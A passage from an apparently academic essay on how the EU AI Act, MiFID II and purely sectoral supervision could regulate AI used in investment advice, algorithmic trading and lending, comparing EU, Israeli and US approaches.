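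One possible remedy is to add investment advice and portfolio management to Annex III. The Act's requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight would then apply, including to software companies that sell advisory tools but fall outside MiFID II. Ghetti and colleagues reject this option because they consider it too blunt for the logic of financial regulation and expect it to worsen the existing tensions between the Act and sectoral rules. Marta's loan gives their concern some support, because it involves a use that legislators deliberately listed and still raises questions about which authority and law govern each step.

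They propose revising MiFID II instead. A "MiFID III" would turn ESMA's guidance into enforceable rules on governance, testing, traceability and the oversight of suitability assessments. The rules would follow the Act's principles, but investment supervisors would apply them alongside the duty to act in the client's best interest, so a firm would have one rulebook for its advice.

The EU has already used a similar technique for machinery. The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. This shows that sectoral law can take over the Act's requirements. This was simpler, though, because the machines in question were already high-risk and the level of protection was settled. For investment advice, legislators would first have to agree on how much protection clients need.

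The proposal has other drawbacks. MiFID II is a directive, so each member state has to write its rules into national law, which takes time and can produce differences between countries. Rules addressed to investment firms would also affect software developers only indirectly, through their contracts with those firms, unless MiFID III covered developers too. Similar duties in two laws can also become inconsistent when legislators amend only one of them.

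The case for reform is stronger for advice than for trading, because MiFID II already requires firms to test their algorithmic trading systems. A program that learns its own strategy remains difficult to supervise. If it places orders that mislead other traders, a supervisor may struggle to show what the program was doing and who should answer for it. Passador and Bravi cite work by Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl on machine learning, market manipulation and collusion when they discuss models whose decisions nobody can readily explain.

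Azzutti's work suggests applying the Act's provider duties to algorithmic trading. Supervisors would then have logs and training records to examine when something went wrong, and the duties would also cover outside developers. But many trading firms build their own programs and would have to reconcile these duties with MiFID II's testing rules. Documenting each program also wouldn't stop several sound ones from selling at once, which is the kind of systemic risk that concerns Keller and colleagues.

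### Sectoral supervision without a general AI law

A country can also leave AI in finance to its financial supervisors and have no horizontal AI law. Israel's government report of December 2025 on AI in finance takes this approach. Banks deal with an authority that understands banking, and the authority can adapt its rules to lending, insurance or trading without waiting for legislators to amend a general list. Financial law would have no separate AI law to overlap with, so much of the overlap that Arnal describes would not arise, though the overlap with data protection law would remain.

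The United States shows how such a system can work and where it can fail. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Passador and Bravi report that the institute designed the framework to be compatible with existing financial rules, and that financial institutions largely follow it even though the institute can't enforce it. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, left AI-related models out of its revised guidance on managing model risk. Financial Investigator notes that this makes it unclear how and where regulators will deal with these models.

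Even if a financial supervisor said nothing about AI, a lender in the EU would still have duties under the AI Act. A purely sectoral system has no such fallback. It also has trouble covering firms that no financial supervisor licenses, such as an AI company that sells the same scoring tool to a bank and a landlord. The bank's supervisor can demand evidence that the tool is fair, but a tenant the landlord rejects because of the tool's score would have to rely on other laws.
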